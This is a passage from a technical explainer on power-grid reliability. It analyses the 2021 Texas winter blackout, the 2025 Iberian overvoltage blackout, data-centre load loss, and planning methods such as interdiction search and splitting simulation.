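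Shortly after midnight on 15 February, reserves fell below 2,300 MW. At 1:20 a.m. operators ordered the first power cuts, of 1,000 MW, but plants kept failing. Between 1:44 and 1:49 another five generators, totalling 1,712 MW, stopped or ran down to zero. At 1:51 the frequency fell below 59.4 hertz, which started a nine-minute timer on protective relays at other power stations. If the timer had run out, those relays would have disconnected about another 17,000 MW of generation. Operators ordered larger and larger cuts, reaching 8,500 MW at 1:55. The frequency rose back above 59.4 hertz in that minute, after 4 minutes and 23 seconds below it.

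The widely quoted figure that Texas was 4 minutes and 37 seconds from collapse is the time left on the relay timer. ERCOT said, in reply to questions published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2021), that a blackout could have occurred if it had not cut substantial demand. The inquiry similarly stated that losing 17,000 MW would "potentially" have blacked out the whole grid.

The cuts reached 20,000 MW that evening and lasted about 70 hours. Utilities had planned to rotate them so that each neighbourhood would lose power only briefly. But the cuts were so large that, after utilities spared hospitals, other critical sites and the circuits reserved for automatic emergency cuts, too few circuits remained to rotate the cuts among. Some people had no power for four days. FERC and NERC count at least 210 deaths, most of them connected to the outages, including from hypothermia and carbon monoxide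 poisoning. Texas later raised its official toll to 246, according to PS-Wiki's *2021 Texas Winter Storm*.

### One cause, three effects

The cold raised demand because many southern homes heat with electricity, and some have resistive backup heaters that draw a lot of power when temperatures drop far enough.

The cold also froze power stations. Northern plants usually house their boilers and turbines in buildings, but many southern ones leave them in the open so that they don't overheat in summer. Across Texas and the neighbouring regions, freezing caused 44% of the unplanned outages, output reductions and failed starts. Mechanical and electrical faults caused another 21%, and these also became more common as the temperature fell. In 81% of the freeze-related outages, the temperature was above the minimum that the owner said the unit was designed for. The owners' stated minimums were untested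 claims, and a planner who treated them as guarantees of robustness would have been badly misled.

The cold also cut the fuel supply. Gas wells bring up water with the gas, and the water freezes in the equipment. At its lowest point, Texas gas production was 70% below January's average. Fuel problems, mostly with gas, caused 31% of the power plant outages, output reductions and failed starts.

The power cuts then worsened the gas shortage, because most of the gas facilities that the inquiry surveyed were not on utilities' lists of critical sites. Loss of electricity, from storm damage and deliberate cuts together, accounted for between a fifth and a quarter of the lost gas production. But the shortage began before the cuts. Of the gas-fired units that had fuel problems, 60% already had them before the first cut.

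Two neighbouring grid regions had the same weather and also lost many plants, but they could import power from farther east, where it was less cold. These imports peaked at nearly 13,000 MW. The two regions still ran short of generation and had to cut power to some customers for a few hours, by up to 2,718 MW in one region and 700 MW in the other. ERCOT could get little outside help because its links to other grids can carry only slightly more than 1,000 MW.

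### Why average outage rates hide common-cause failure

Planners commonly estimate the risk of a shortage by simulating each plant's outages independently, at its average rate. ERCOT's seasonal scenarios instead used outage totals from past winters, which include failures with a shared cause only to the extent that they occurred in those winters. Neither method accounts for a storm that disables many plants at once and has no precedent in recent records.

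Take a grid of 100 equal plants at the moment of highest winter demand. Each is out of service with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. On average five are out. The chance that exactly k are out is

C(100, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(100 − k)

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k plants from 100. Adding this up from k = 30 to 100 gives about 1 in 10^15, so losing 30 plants at once is as good as impossible.

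Now suppose there is a 1% chance each winter that the peak comes in deep cold, when every plant has a 40% chance of being out. The average outage rate is then

0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 40% = 5.35%

which an engineer could easily mistake for noise in the data. But in deep cold about 40 plants are out on average, and the chance of losing at least 30 is 98.5%. The overall chance of losing 30 is therefore just under 1%, some ten trillion times higher than before.

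| Assumption | Average outage rate | Chance of losing 14 or more plants | Chance of losing 30 or more plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent outages | 5% | 0.05% | About 1 in 10^15 |
| Independent outages at the corrected average rate | 5.35% | 0.09% | About 1 in 200 trillion |
| 5% normally, 40% in deep cold | 5.35% | 1.05% | 0.99% |

The middle row shows that getting the average right barely helps if the model still treats outages as independent. Raising the number of spare plants from 13 to 29, with the total held at 100 and demand lowered to match, only cuts the risk of a shortage from 1.05% to 0.99%, because deep cold disables the spare plants along with the rest. Reducing the 40% failure rate in deep cold would help far more.

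Records are unlikely to reveal the problem in time. There is a 74% chance that 30 winters pass without a deep-cold peak, in which case the data show only a 5% outage rate. The example also understates the danger because the table leaves out the higher demand in deep cold.

### One day in ten years

The traditional North American standard for adequate generation allows a shortfall on one day in ten years. Planners simulate many possible years and count the days on which generation falls short of demand, even briefly. The average, known as the loss-of-load expectation, should be no more than 0.1 days a year.

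The standard counts days with a shortage but ignores how large each shortage is. A grid that is short 100 MW for one hour once in ten years just meets it, and so does a grid that is short 20,000 MW for 24 hours once in ten years, though the second fails to supply 4,800 times as much energy. Ignoring size leaves out a great deal because blackout sizes are heavy-tailed.

The power cuts in Texas lasted about three days. A grid that had such a disaster every 30 years, and no other shortages, would average 0.1 days of shortage a year and meet the reliability standard. If the disaster happened every 25 years, the grid would average 0.12 days and narrowly fail. In the worked example, the grid with 13 spare plants runs short at about one winter peak in 95, even with deep cold included. If each shortage lasted three days, that grid would average only 0.03 days a year.

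FERC and NERC mention that some regions also calculate the expected number of hours of shortage and the expected unserved energy. Unserved energy distinguishes a small shortage from a huge one, but it is still an average over simulated years, so a simulation that treats outages as independent will get it wrong too.

### Rules for plants and planners

After the 2011 cold spell, FERC and NERC recommended winterisation, which means protecting equipment from cold with measures such as insulation, heating cables and windbreaks. The recommendations were voluntary. In the two regions where freezing was the main cause of outages in 2021, over 40% of the plant owners and operators who answered the inquiry said they had not adopted specific measures from the 2011 report or from NERC's guideline. ERCOT inspected about 80 units a year, but neither it nor the state regulator could enforce a minimum standard,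 as Magness told ERCOT's board nine days after the cuts began.

Texas has since made winterisation compulsory. In *Weatherization Overview* (2026), Kezell credits rules from the state's utility and gas regulators with improving reliability in extreme weather. ERCOT's *Post-Event Report Winter Storm Fern* (2026) lists mandatory winterisation and inspections among its preparations. In 2024 the federal regulator FERC approved new operating standards that require grid operators to define extreme cold in advance, set a suitable reserve for it and make five-day hourly forecasts of conditions (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Approves Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP-011-4 and TOP-002-5*, 2024).

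Those rules concern plants and daily operations. FERC addressed long-term planning in June 2023 with Order 896, *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Weather*, which directed NERC to write a standard for extreme heat and cold. The resulting standard, *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Temperature Events* (TPL-008-1), in effect requires stress tests from the organisations that study whether the transmission network will cope in future years.

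The test starts from a benchmark event, a particular spell of extreme heat or cold. NERC's *Consideration of FERC Order 896 Directives* (2024) says the choice of event must take account of at least 40 years of temperature data, including recent years. NERC supplies predefined events based on 43 years of weather records. According to FERC, planners in the same zone must coordinate their assessments at least once every five years. Forty years of data has a good chance of including cold that comes once every 25 years. But an event taken from the record can't be colder than the coldest one in it, and reweighting methods have the same limitation.

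Planners must then simulate the grid under that weather in two ways. Steady-state analysis checks whether lines are overloaded or voltages are out of range once the grid has settled after a failure. Transient stability analysis covers the first seconds after the failure, when generators may lose synchronism with each other. Order 896 requires both to reflect which power sources would be available in such weather and its effects across a wide area. This is the order's main improvement over testing one failure at a time, because planners can no longer assume that all the other generators will be working on the coldest day. Planners also vary the assumptions in a sensitivity analysis.

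If the simulated grid misses the performance requirements, planners must in specified cases write a corrective action plan to fix the weakness. The standard's first requirement took effect on 1 April 2026, according to a timeline from Texas RE (2025), the regional reliability body. Five more follow on 1 April 2028 and the rest on 1 April 2030, more than nine years after the Texas blackout. The severe winters so far therefore provide some evidence about winterised plants and better operations, but almost none about the planning standard.

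### Later winters

*CEO Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation by ERCOT's current chief executive, compares seven storms using ERCOT's own severity index. Its outage figures are the peak share of generating capacity out of service, excluding wind, solar and batteries.

| Winter storm | Severity index | Capacity out |
|---|---|---|
| Uri, February 2021 | 2,886.5 | 33.1% |
| Landon, February 2022 | 323.5 | 12.6% |
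| Elliott, December 2022 | 763 | 18.6% |
| Heather, January 2024 | 1,200 | 10.5% |
| Enzo, January 2025 | 209 | 9.9% |
| Kingston, February 2025 | 186 | 7.7% |
| Fern, January 2026 | 387 | 7.1% |

Comparing storms of similar severity gives the best evidence of progress. Fern was slightly more severe than Landon, and Heather was much more severe than Elliott, yet each disabled little more than half as much capacity as the earlier storm. But no storm after Uri was even half as severe, and Fern was only 13% as severe. Equipment that works in moderate cold may still freeze at much lower temperatures, so using the trend in the table to predict the effects of another Uri would be a guess.

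During Fern, ice disabled about 13,500 MW of wind capacity, but ERCOT's *System Operations Update* (2026) reports adequate generation and reserves throughout. Demand peaked at 75,922 MW and would have reached about 84,558 MW if some large customers had not cut their use, according to ERCOT (2026). The higher figure is 10% above the estimated peak for Uri, even though the weather was far milder. KRGV's *Texas power grid weathered another winter storm* reports that Texas officials expect demand to grow greatly over the next five years as companies build data centres and the population rises. If a storm like Uri happened again, the grid would be better protected but would have much more demand to serve.

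Grids farther east had a similar emergency in December 2022. According to POWER Magazine, Winter Storm Elliott caused 90,500 MW of simultaneous unplanned outages across the Eastern Interconnection, the network that covers most of the eastern half of the country, and operators in the Southeast cut 5,400 MW of demand. FERC found that operators did not have to cut off any customers during the storms of January 2024. In January 2025, outages peaked at 71,022 MW across the Eastern and Texas networks, and operators again did not deliberately cut power to customers.

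Fern was a closer call in the East than in Texas. It lasted 19 days across the Midwest, Northeast and South, and grid operators declared 26 energy emergencies, two of them at the highest level. NERC's chief executive told Congress that about a million people lost power through damage to local lines but operators ordered no cuts, and he called the storm "a near-miss event" (Robb, 2026). In September 2026 a joint review credited better preparation, the new cold-weather standards and emergency orders from the Energy Secretary that made more plants available. FERC says that outages were comparable to those of January 2025, so the drop reported in *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms* (Howland, 2026) must be relative to older storms. Howland also credits transfers of power between regions, which work only while neighbouring regions have power to spare.

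NERC considers most generators prepared for extreme cold in the winter of 2026–27 (Walton, 2026, *Most generators prepared for extreme cold, but risks remain*). Its main concern is now that pipeline and transmission constraints could cause shortages in parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England (Walton, 2026, *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*).

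### Paying for rare cold

Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that the 2021 outages cost the Texas economy $80 billion to $130 billion, and argued that losses of this size justified winterisation. If such a storm comes every 25 years and a repeat costs the same, the expected loss is about $3.2 billion to $5.2 billion a year. Spending up to that amount each year would be worthwhile if it prevented the whole loss, but actual measures prevent only part of it and so justify less spending.

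Plant owners pay for protection against cold, but their customers suffer most of the losses. High prices during a shortage are supposed to give owners a reason to invest. Wholesale electricity in Texas averaged about $6,580 per megawatt-hour from 14 to 19 February 2021, compared with $21 in January, so a 100 MW plant that ran throughout could have sold about $95 million of power. Spread over 25 years, though, that is under $4 million a year, and an owner who expects to sell the plant within ten years may reasonably gamble on mild weather. A gas plant's owner also gains nothing from insulating pipes if the wells that supply the plant freeze. FERC and NERC recommended making protection compulsory and giving owners an opportunity to recover the cost of retrofits.

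Even less extreme cold causes trouble, and the inquiry counted four events in ten years in which cold put the grid at risk. That weakens the argument opponents of heavy spending can make from the 31 years between the last two extreme cold spells. "We can't think about these as black swan events anymore," Jeff Dennis of the trade group Advanced Energy Economy told Utility Dive (2021).

People who agree on spending more still disagree about what to buy. Robb told Congress that Fern showed the need to keep enough generation of the right types, and the joint review of 2026 called for more gas infrastructure. Goggin (2026) testified to Congress that, in the central grid region that had also cut power in 2021, outage rates at Fern's peak were 25% for gas plants, 11% for coal and 1% for wind. A working turbine counts as available even in still air, so wind's low rate does not mean that it was windy.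 The rate for gas is far above the few percent that a gas plant's ordinary record might suggest, so new gas plants that depend on the same wells and pipelines would add much less protection than their capacity implies.

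## The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The blackout that hit mainland Spain and Portugal at 12:33 on 28 April 2025 began on a mild, sunny Monday with normal demand, whereas the Texas blackout began with weather more severe than any of the planners' scenarios. More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. At least eight people may have died from related causes, such as candle fires and generator fumes.

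A panel of 49 experts investigated the blackout for ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, and published its final report on 20 March 2026. The panel's press briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describes the event as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first to result from overvoltage (voltage too high for the equipment).

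### Reactive power and the N-1 rule

In an alternating-current grid, voltage and current swing back and forth, 50 times a second in Europe. When they swing in step, power flows steadily from power stations to customers. Coils and capacitors shift the current out of step with the voltage, so some power moves back and forth without doing useful work. Engineers call this reactive power and measure it in megavars (MVAr). Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the local voltage, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage.

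A long high-voltage line does both. It supplies reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage V, and absorbs it in proportion to the square of the current I that it carries:

net reactive power supplied ≈ BV² − XI²

B and X depend on how the line is built. If the current halves, the absorption falls by three-quarters, so lightly loaded lines raise the voltage. Operators can counter this by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. Some generators can also absorb more reactive power as the voltage rises. If the voltage at a power station still gets too high, a protective relay disconnects the station to prevent damage.

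Under the N-1 rule, a grid with N major components in service must keep working after losing any one of them. Control rooms check this with software that starts from the grid's current state, simulates losing one line, transformer or generator at a time, and calculates the flows and voltages once the grid has settled after each loss. If a loss would push any flow or voltage outside its limits, operators adjust the grid in advance.

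*The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) points out that these checks cover voltages on the transmission network but not the thresholds of relays inside power stations. The checks also describe the state the grid settles into after a failure, whereas relays can act within a second.

### From oscillations to collapse

Two oscillations disturbed the grid in the half hour before the blackout. From 12:03 to 12:08, an electronic converter in southern Spain caused power and voltage to swing 0.63 times a second. From 12:19 to 12:22, generators in different parts of Europe swung against each other about once every five seconds.

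Red Eléctrica, Spain's grid operator, described its response to the oscillations in *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025). Its staff connected more transmission lines and reduced exports to France and Portugal. They also disconnected some shunt reactors, because the oscillations had pulled voltages on the 400 kV network as low as 375 kV. These steps damped the oscillations, but they all tended to raise the voltage. Lower exports meant less current in the lines, and the solar plants that cut output to reduce exports also absorbed less reactive power.

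Voltages rose from 12:22, and operators began reconnecting reactors. They also asked a gas-fired plant in Andalusia to start up and help control the voltage, but it could not be ready until 14:00. At 12:30 voltages were still within Spain's limits.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and smaller wind and solar units reduce output or disconnect, removing another 208 MW |
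| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, and the grid collapses |

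The large renewable plants that reduced output in the first 48 seconds operated at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in a constant ratio to their useful output. Albustami and Taha calculate that, at a typical power factor of 0.98, reducing output by 500 MW removes about 100 MVAr of absorption. The Granada disconnection removed another 165 MVAr, so it did more to raise the voltage than the larger cut in output before it.

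Each further disconnection also raised the voltage. In a hypothetical example, five plants have relays that disconnect them if the voltage rises by 1.0, 1.3, 1.7, 2.1 and 2.5 percentage points. A change elsewhere raises the voltage by 1.0 point, and each plant that disconnects raises it by another 0.4. The first plant disconnects and the rise reaches 1.4 points, which disconnects the second and brings the rise to 1.8. The other three then disconnect in the same way. If the second plant's relay had been set to act at 1.5 points, the cascade would have stopped after one plant.

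Generators on a connected alternating-current grid have to turn in step. The loss of generation made the Iberian generators drift out of step with the rest of Europe, and relays disconnected the lines between them. The direct-current link was set to send constant power to France, so it kept exporting while Spain ran short.

### Narrow margins and weak voltage control

Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, while Portugal's limit was 420 kV. Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. Spain's limit was therefore at most 5 kV below the voltage at which plants could disconnect, and for some plants there was no margin. A limit of 420 kV would have left a margin of 15 to 20 kV. Near Granada, the voltage rose by 16 to 17 kV in about a minute.

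The Granada transformer disconnected even though the voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, below both countries' limits. Its relay measured the 220 kV side, where the transformer's fixed setting produced a higher voltage relative to nominal. The relay tripped without delay at 10% above nominal, while the 400 kV side was 4.5% above. An operator watching the 400 kV side could not have seen how close the relay was to tripping.

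Renewable plants at fixed power factor could not respond to the rising voltage. Conventional plants were supposed to, but several large ones matched their reactive power reference values less than 75% of the time, the minimum the rules required. The rules set no response time and no financial penalty for falling short. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that the grid operator assessed compliance afterwards, from 12 samples an hour. The grid collapsed 27 seconds after the first large disconnection, so the whole cascade could fit between two samples. Just before the voltage rose, fixed-power-factor plants in southern Spain were absorbing 2,300 MVAr, while conventional units were absorbing only 74 MVAr.

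Shunt reactors could have absorbed more reactive power, but at 12:32 operators had only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity connected. They had disconnected some reactors during the oscillations and had to reconnect them manually, which took too long.

Many plants also had protection settings that violated requirements or did not suit the grid. At least ten disconnections broke the rules, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Some relays tripped instantly, without a delay to allow a brief voltage spike to pass. Data from two inverter manufacturers showed that rooftop solar systems disconnected as transmission voltages rose. Grid operators could not monitor or control most of these systems.

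### Why cutting demand did not help

In Texas, cutting off customers stopped the frequency from falling and saved the grid. Spain and Portugal had automatic schemes to do the same, and the panel found that they worked as designed. But these schemes respond mainly to low frequency. While Iberia was still synchronized with the rest of Europe, generators in other countries supported its frequency, so the schemes were not triggered when voltage rose dangerously. Klaus Kaschnitz, who co-led the panel, put the point of no return at 12:33:18, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*. The frequency was only beginning to fall at that point.

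Cutting demand can also make overvoltage worse. It reduces the current in the lines, disconnects customers' equipment that absorbs reactive power, and may disconnect rooftop solar. In a simulation by Albustami and Taha, automatic schemes cut 6,600 MW of demand in half a second. Voltages at the renewable plants rose to as much as 31% above nominal, and the last ten plants disconnected.

Greater inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in speed, would not have prevented the blackout either. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's conclusion that Iberia would have lost synchronism even with much higher inertia. Inertia slows changes in frequency but does not in itself absorb reactive power.

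### What the security checks showed

Digital Substation reports that grid operators' coordination calculations found the system N-1 secure that morning. Those calculations simulate the loss of one component at a time, but the voltage began rising after a change in generation schedules, without a component failing. The first large disconnection, of 355 MW, was smaller than the loss of one large nuclear reactor. Red Eléctrica describes the blackout as a convergence of factors that went beyond the N-1 criterion.

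The checks also assumed that generators would comply with their obligations. Red Eléctrica (2025) said in its June 2025 summary that its daily calculations always make this assumption. Such calculations cannot reveal the danger of plants that provide less voltage control than the rules require or disconnect too soon.

Official alarm thresholds also failed to catch the problem. According to an extract from the panel's report, reposted on a Spanish blog as *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), Spain's voltage was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds. Europe's incident classification counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds. The earlier oscillations did not breach any criterion.

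According to Red Eléctrica, voltage rose by about 30 kV at some substations between 11:04 and 11:09, and railway transformers at two of them disconnected while the transmission voltage was within limits. The company calls this a possible prelude to what happened later elsewhere on a larger scale, and suggests that the transformers' owner had adjusted them too slowly. It still maintains that there was no sign of the coming blackout at noon.

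EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) lists further warning signs. Spain had a history of overvoltage disconnections. It scheduled fewer voltage-controlling units for 28 April than for any other day in 2025, and operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning. According to Strategic Energy Europe, one of the ten scheduled units had become unavailable the day before, and the operator did not replace it. EPRI's review was paid for by Iberdrola and Endesa, two utilities with an interest in how blame is divided between generators and the grid operator, though scheduling records and switching logs are easier to check than opinions about blame. EPRI also notes that public reports do not document which decision-support tools Red Eléctrica's control room had or how well they worked.

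### What a stress test would have needed

Albustami and Taha tried to reproduce the cascade on a synthetic grid with 2,000 connection points. They added renewable plants and applied some of the changes that preceded the blackout, such as lower exports and more connected lines. In 57 simulations of this grid and its variants, at most four plants disconnected and the area never separated from its neighbours.

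They then made ten changes at once to make the grid more like Spain's, including taking conventional units offline, weakening the links to other areas, adding surplus reactive power, slowing the conventional units' voltage control and including small solar systems with their own relays. A drop of 708 MW in renewable output now caused a collapse, and the area separated 4.1 seconds after the first plant disconnected. They repeated the simulation with one condition changed at a time.

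| Change to the simulation | Large renewable plants lost before separation | Time from first plant loss to separation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 4.1 seconds |
| Renewable output does not drop | 0 | No separation |
| Renewable plants adjust reactive power to voltage | 0 | No separation |
| Grid keeps the reactive absorption of disconnected plants | 6 | 40.0 seconds |
| No surplus reactive power | 4 | 17.3 seconds |
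| Most exposed plant starts 3% of nominal voltage below its relay setting, instead of 1% | 4 | 17.2 seconds |

The grid would have passed a test that included the drop in output but assumed that renewable plants controlled voltage. Testers would therefore have to vary several permitted deviations together.

Such a combination can look much rarer than it is if, as in Texas, the conditions share a cause but are treated as independent. Suppose six conditions, such as low demand and few conventional units online, each occur on one day in five. If they are independent, all six coincide about once in 43 years. But sunny spring weekdays might bring four of them together. If those four always coincide and the other two are independent, all six occur about once in 125 days.

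The simulation does not prove that engineers could have predicted the blackout, because Albustami and Taha knew what had happened when they chose the ten changes, and their grid differs from Iberia's. The simulated grid lost generation much faster, for example, and a different plant disconnected first. Even the panel's detailed investigation could not fully account for the voltage with static models, which reproduced only 3 to 4 kV of the 16 to 17 kV rise near Granada.

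Searching for failures also takes a lot of computing if every case needs a full simulation. Albustami and Taha developed a faster screening method that estimates whether an event will trigger relays elsewhere. On four other test grids, it flagged all 55 events that caused further disconnections within a second, along with five that caused none. It certified 122 others as safe, and full simulations of those events showed no plant disconnecting within that second. These robustness certificates cover only a simplified model and a fixed list of events, and nobody has yet compared the method with field measurements.

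The certificates require precise data. With measurements from the transmission network alone, the method could not certify any event, because it couldn't determine the voltage at the relays. An uncertainty of 1% of nominal voltage in the relay settings removed almost every certificate. However good its search algorithm, a Spanish stress test would have needed the settings that plants actually used, the positions of their transformer taps, and a realistic range for the behaviour of unseen rooftop systems.

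Albustami and Taha conclude that the exact sequence was hard to predict but the underlying weaknesses were visible. That seems right, since the panel found similar root causes in a 2024 incident in southeast Europe, and a separate investigation attributed a blackout in North Macedonia to overvoltage, according to Balkan Green Energy News.

### Recommendations and the dispute over renewables

The panel's recommendations are voluntary. It wants generators to control voltage dynamically wherever possible instead of using a fixed power factor. It also recommends automatic switching for shunt reactors, real-time monitoring of reactive power reserves, and a voltage limit of 420 kV in Spain. It says grid operators should verify protection settings and investigate every unexpected disconnection. If Spain had done this routinely, the earlier overvoltage disconnections might have revealed bad settings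 before the blackout. The panel also wants small solar systems to stay connected through brief voltage spikes and emergency schemes to respond to fast voltage changes.

"The problem is not renewable energy, but voltage control," ENTSO-E's chair, Damián Cortinas, told reporters (quoted in Science Media Centre Spain, *Final blackout report by European operators*, 2026). Many people blamed renewables for the blackout. It raised doubts about Spain's dependence on them and its plan to close nuclear plants, though the government and some experts rejected the criticism (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026).

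Renewable plants contributed to the blackout. Their falling output helped start the voltage rise, and they supplied most of the generation lost in the first three large trips. Red Eléctrica traced the first oscillation to one solar plant in Badajoz. But Spanish rules had renewable plants operate at a fixed power factor, even though many inverters can control voltage if the rules and settings allow it. In the simulation, letting them do so prevented every disconnection of a large renewable plant. This suggests the problem was more how Spain operated its renewable plants than how many it had. Conventional plants also failed to control voltage properly, so keeping more of them online would have helped only if they had done so.

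Spain revised its voltage-control procedure in June 2025. In a statement carried by Strategic Energy Europe, solar and renewable trade associations said full implementation would take several more months and asked for rules that let renewables control voltage dynamically. The dispute between Red Eléctrica and the generating companies is harder to settle because the panel's mandate excluded liability. Red Eléctrica says some plants disconnected wrongly and others failed to control voltage, while EPRI's review highlights how few units the operator had scheduled.

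### When data centres disconnect

A large drop in demand can start a similar process. Data centres have protection that disconnects them from the grid when the voltage leaves a set range. A short circuit on one transmission line can briefly lower the voltage over a wide area, and many data centres may then disconnect together. Transmission lines then carry less current, which raises the voltage, and the surplus of generation raises the frequency.

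Another common-cause failure occurred in Virginia in July 2024, when about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand disconnected from the grid after a fault. An N-1 study that removed the faulty line but assumed that customers stayed connected would have missed this loss of demand.

*The Race between Protection and Control* (Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha, 2026) cites the Iberian blackout and the Virginia event, and examines how fast a grid must respond. In one simulation, a large customer disconnected from a small test grid, and the voltage at a renewable plant immediately exceeded its relay's threshold. After 0.16 seconds, the relay disconnected the plant, and nine more plants then disconnected. When the plants absorbed an extra 48 MVAr of reactive power in another simulation, the voltage fell enough to reset the relay after 0.13 seconds, and no plant disconnected.

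The speed of the reserve matters as much as its amount. The fastest device in these simulations started to act after 20 milliseconds, while manually switched reactors took 30 seconds. If a relay acts before any device can respond, no amount of reserve will help, and operators have to prevent the voltage jump or lengthen the relay's delay. Some relays reset only after the voltage falls 2% below the level that triggered them, and this 2% gap can change the required reserve as much as the relay's delay does.

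ERCOT has warned about sudden losses of large loads in Texas. Its grid is much smaller than the one in the eastern United States and has weak links to its neighbours, so losing the same amount of demand would raise its frequency more.

On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level, about data centres and other large computing loads that disconnect unexpectedly or change their demand rapidly. Utility Dive's *Reliability* reports that grid planners and operators had to take seven actions by 3 August, covering how they model, study, operate, protect and control these loads. NERC had used an earlier Level 2 alert to ask what the industry was doing, and found that most respondents lacked adequate procedures.

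Planners must now list in detail the data, settings and parameters they need from computing loads, and transmission operators should require that information as a condition of connecting to the grid. Planners must also collect figures such as each site's minimum and maximum demand and how much of it comes from computers rather than cooling. Until they also have the sites' protection settings, they cannot reliably predict how many data centres a fault will disconnect.

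## Searching for grid failures and certifying neural networks in grid operation

An N-1 check of a grid with 1,000 components takes 1,000 simulations. Checking every pair of failures takes 499,500, and checking every set of three takes 166,167,000. At one second per simulation, the pairs take about six days, the sets of three more than five years, and the sets of four about 1,300 years. These times are for only one level of demand and one pattern of generation.

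Engineers have two main ways to avoid simulating every combination of failures. Attacker-defender optimisation searches for the most damaging set, while splitting, a form of rare-event simulation, estimates how often small failures grow into large blackouts.

### Finding the most damaging outages

Salmeron, Wood and Baldick (2004), in *Analysis of Electric Grid Security Under Terrorist Threat*, framed the search as a contest. An imaginary attacker disables some components, and the grid operator then adjusts the remaining generators to limit the damage:

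max over x of [ min over y of cost(x, y) ]

Here x is the set of components the attacker disables, limited by the attacker's resources, and y is the operator's response. The cost is mainly a penalty for unmet demand. The structure resembles the search for a worst-case distribution, except that the attacker picks a set of outages instead of moving data.

The inner problem is an optimal power flow, the calculation that sets generator outputs to meet demand as cheaply as possible without exceeding the limits of generators and lines. Salmeron and colleagues used the "DC" version, a linear approximation that ignores reactive power and is quick to solve. The outer problem is harder because of the number of combinations, so they used a heuristic:

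1. Solve the optimal power flow for the undamaged grid.
2. Use the resulting power flows to estimate how valuable each component is as a target.
3. Choose the affordable set of targets with the highest total value, excluding sets already tried.
4. Solve the power flow again without those components and record the unmet demand.
5. Average each component's value over the rounds so far and return to step 3.

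The search was tested on a standard test grid with 2,850 MW of demand. Cutting an overhead line took one attacker, disabling a transformer took two, and disabling a substation took three. One plan for six attackers cut off 1,373 MW, or 48% of demand, and another cut off 1,258 MW. The hardest searches took only about 200 seconds on a 1 GHz computer.

Linking two copies of the grid usually reduced the damage. In one comparison, the single grid lost 2,311 MW, while the linked pair, facing twice as many attackers, lost 4,000 MW rather than double the single grid's loss (4,622 MW). But a very small group of attackers did proportionately more damage to the linked pair, apparently because it could concentrate on the weak points of one half.

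The heuristic may not find the worst plan, so each result is a lower bound. The model also leaves out cascading failures, because it measures unmet demand after operators have restored the undamaged equipment. Salmeron, Wood and Baldick (2009), in *Worst-Case Interdiction Analysis of Large-Scale Electric Power Grids*, later developed a method for large grids that finds the worst plan if one assumption holds, but they had checked that assumption only by experiment.

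The attacker can also represent bad luck or bad weather. *Exact and Heuristic Approaches for the Stochastic N-k Interdiction in Power Grids* (2024) describes it as "nature or an adversary". But an unrestricted attacker can pick lines at opposite ends of the country that no storm would hit together. *Credible Interdiction for Transmission Systems* (2019) restricts the attacker to components that are close together, either geographically or in the network. A planner could use the geographic restriction to search for the worst ice storm.

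DC models can't represent overvoltage, which caused the Iberian blackout. The full "AC" equations can, but they make the search much harder. Cho, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neural Approximations for Bilevel Adversarial Problems in Power Grids*, train a neural network to predict how much demand the operator would have to cut for a given set of failed lines. An optimiser then searches for the line failures that maximise this prediction. Without further constraints, it may choose failures for which the prediction is badly wrong, so Cho and colleagues also require the resulting power flows to satisfy a relaxed version of the AC equations.

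On test grids with 14 and 118 buses (connection points), their results were on average within 5.8% of those from conventional methods, and each search took less than a minute. They excluded any set of outages that splits the grid into islands, because each island needs its own power balance. The method therefore couldn't find a separation like the one between Iberia and France.

### Splitting a cascade into stages

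Knowing the worst set of outages does not tell a planner how likely it is. Suppose that one initial fault in 10,000 grows into a major blackout. Estimating this rate with a standard error of 10% takes about a million ordinary simulations, nearly all of which end after a minor disturbance. Splitting spends more of the effort on the cascades that are already getting worse:

1. Choose a measure of progress, such as the demand lost so far, and set levels at, say, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 MW.
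2. Start many simulations from random initial faults, and run each until it dies out or reaches the first level.
3. Whenever a run reaches the level, save the complete state of the simulated grid.
4. Restart several copies from each saved state with new random numbers, and run them until they die out or reach the next level.
5. Repeat up to the last level, then multiply together the fractions of runs that succeeded at each stage.

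If a tenth of the runs succeed at each of the four stages, the estimate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000

If the runs were independent, about 3,600 per stage, or 14,400 in all, would give the same 10% standard error as the million ordinary simulations, with roughly one-seventieth as many runs. The actual reduction is smaller because copies restarted from the same state tend to behave similarly, and they behave identically if nothing after the restart is random.

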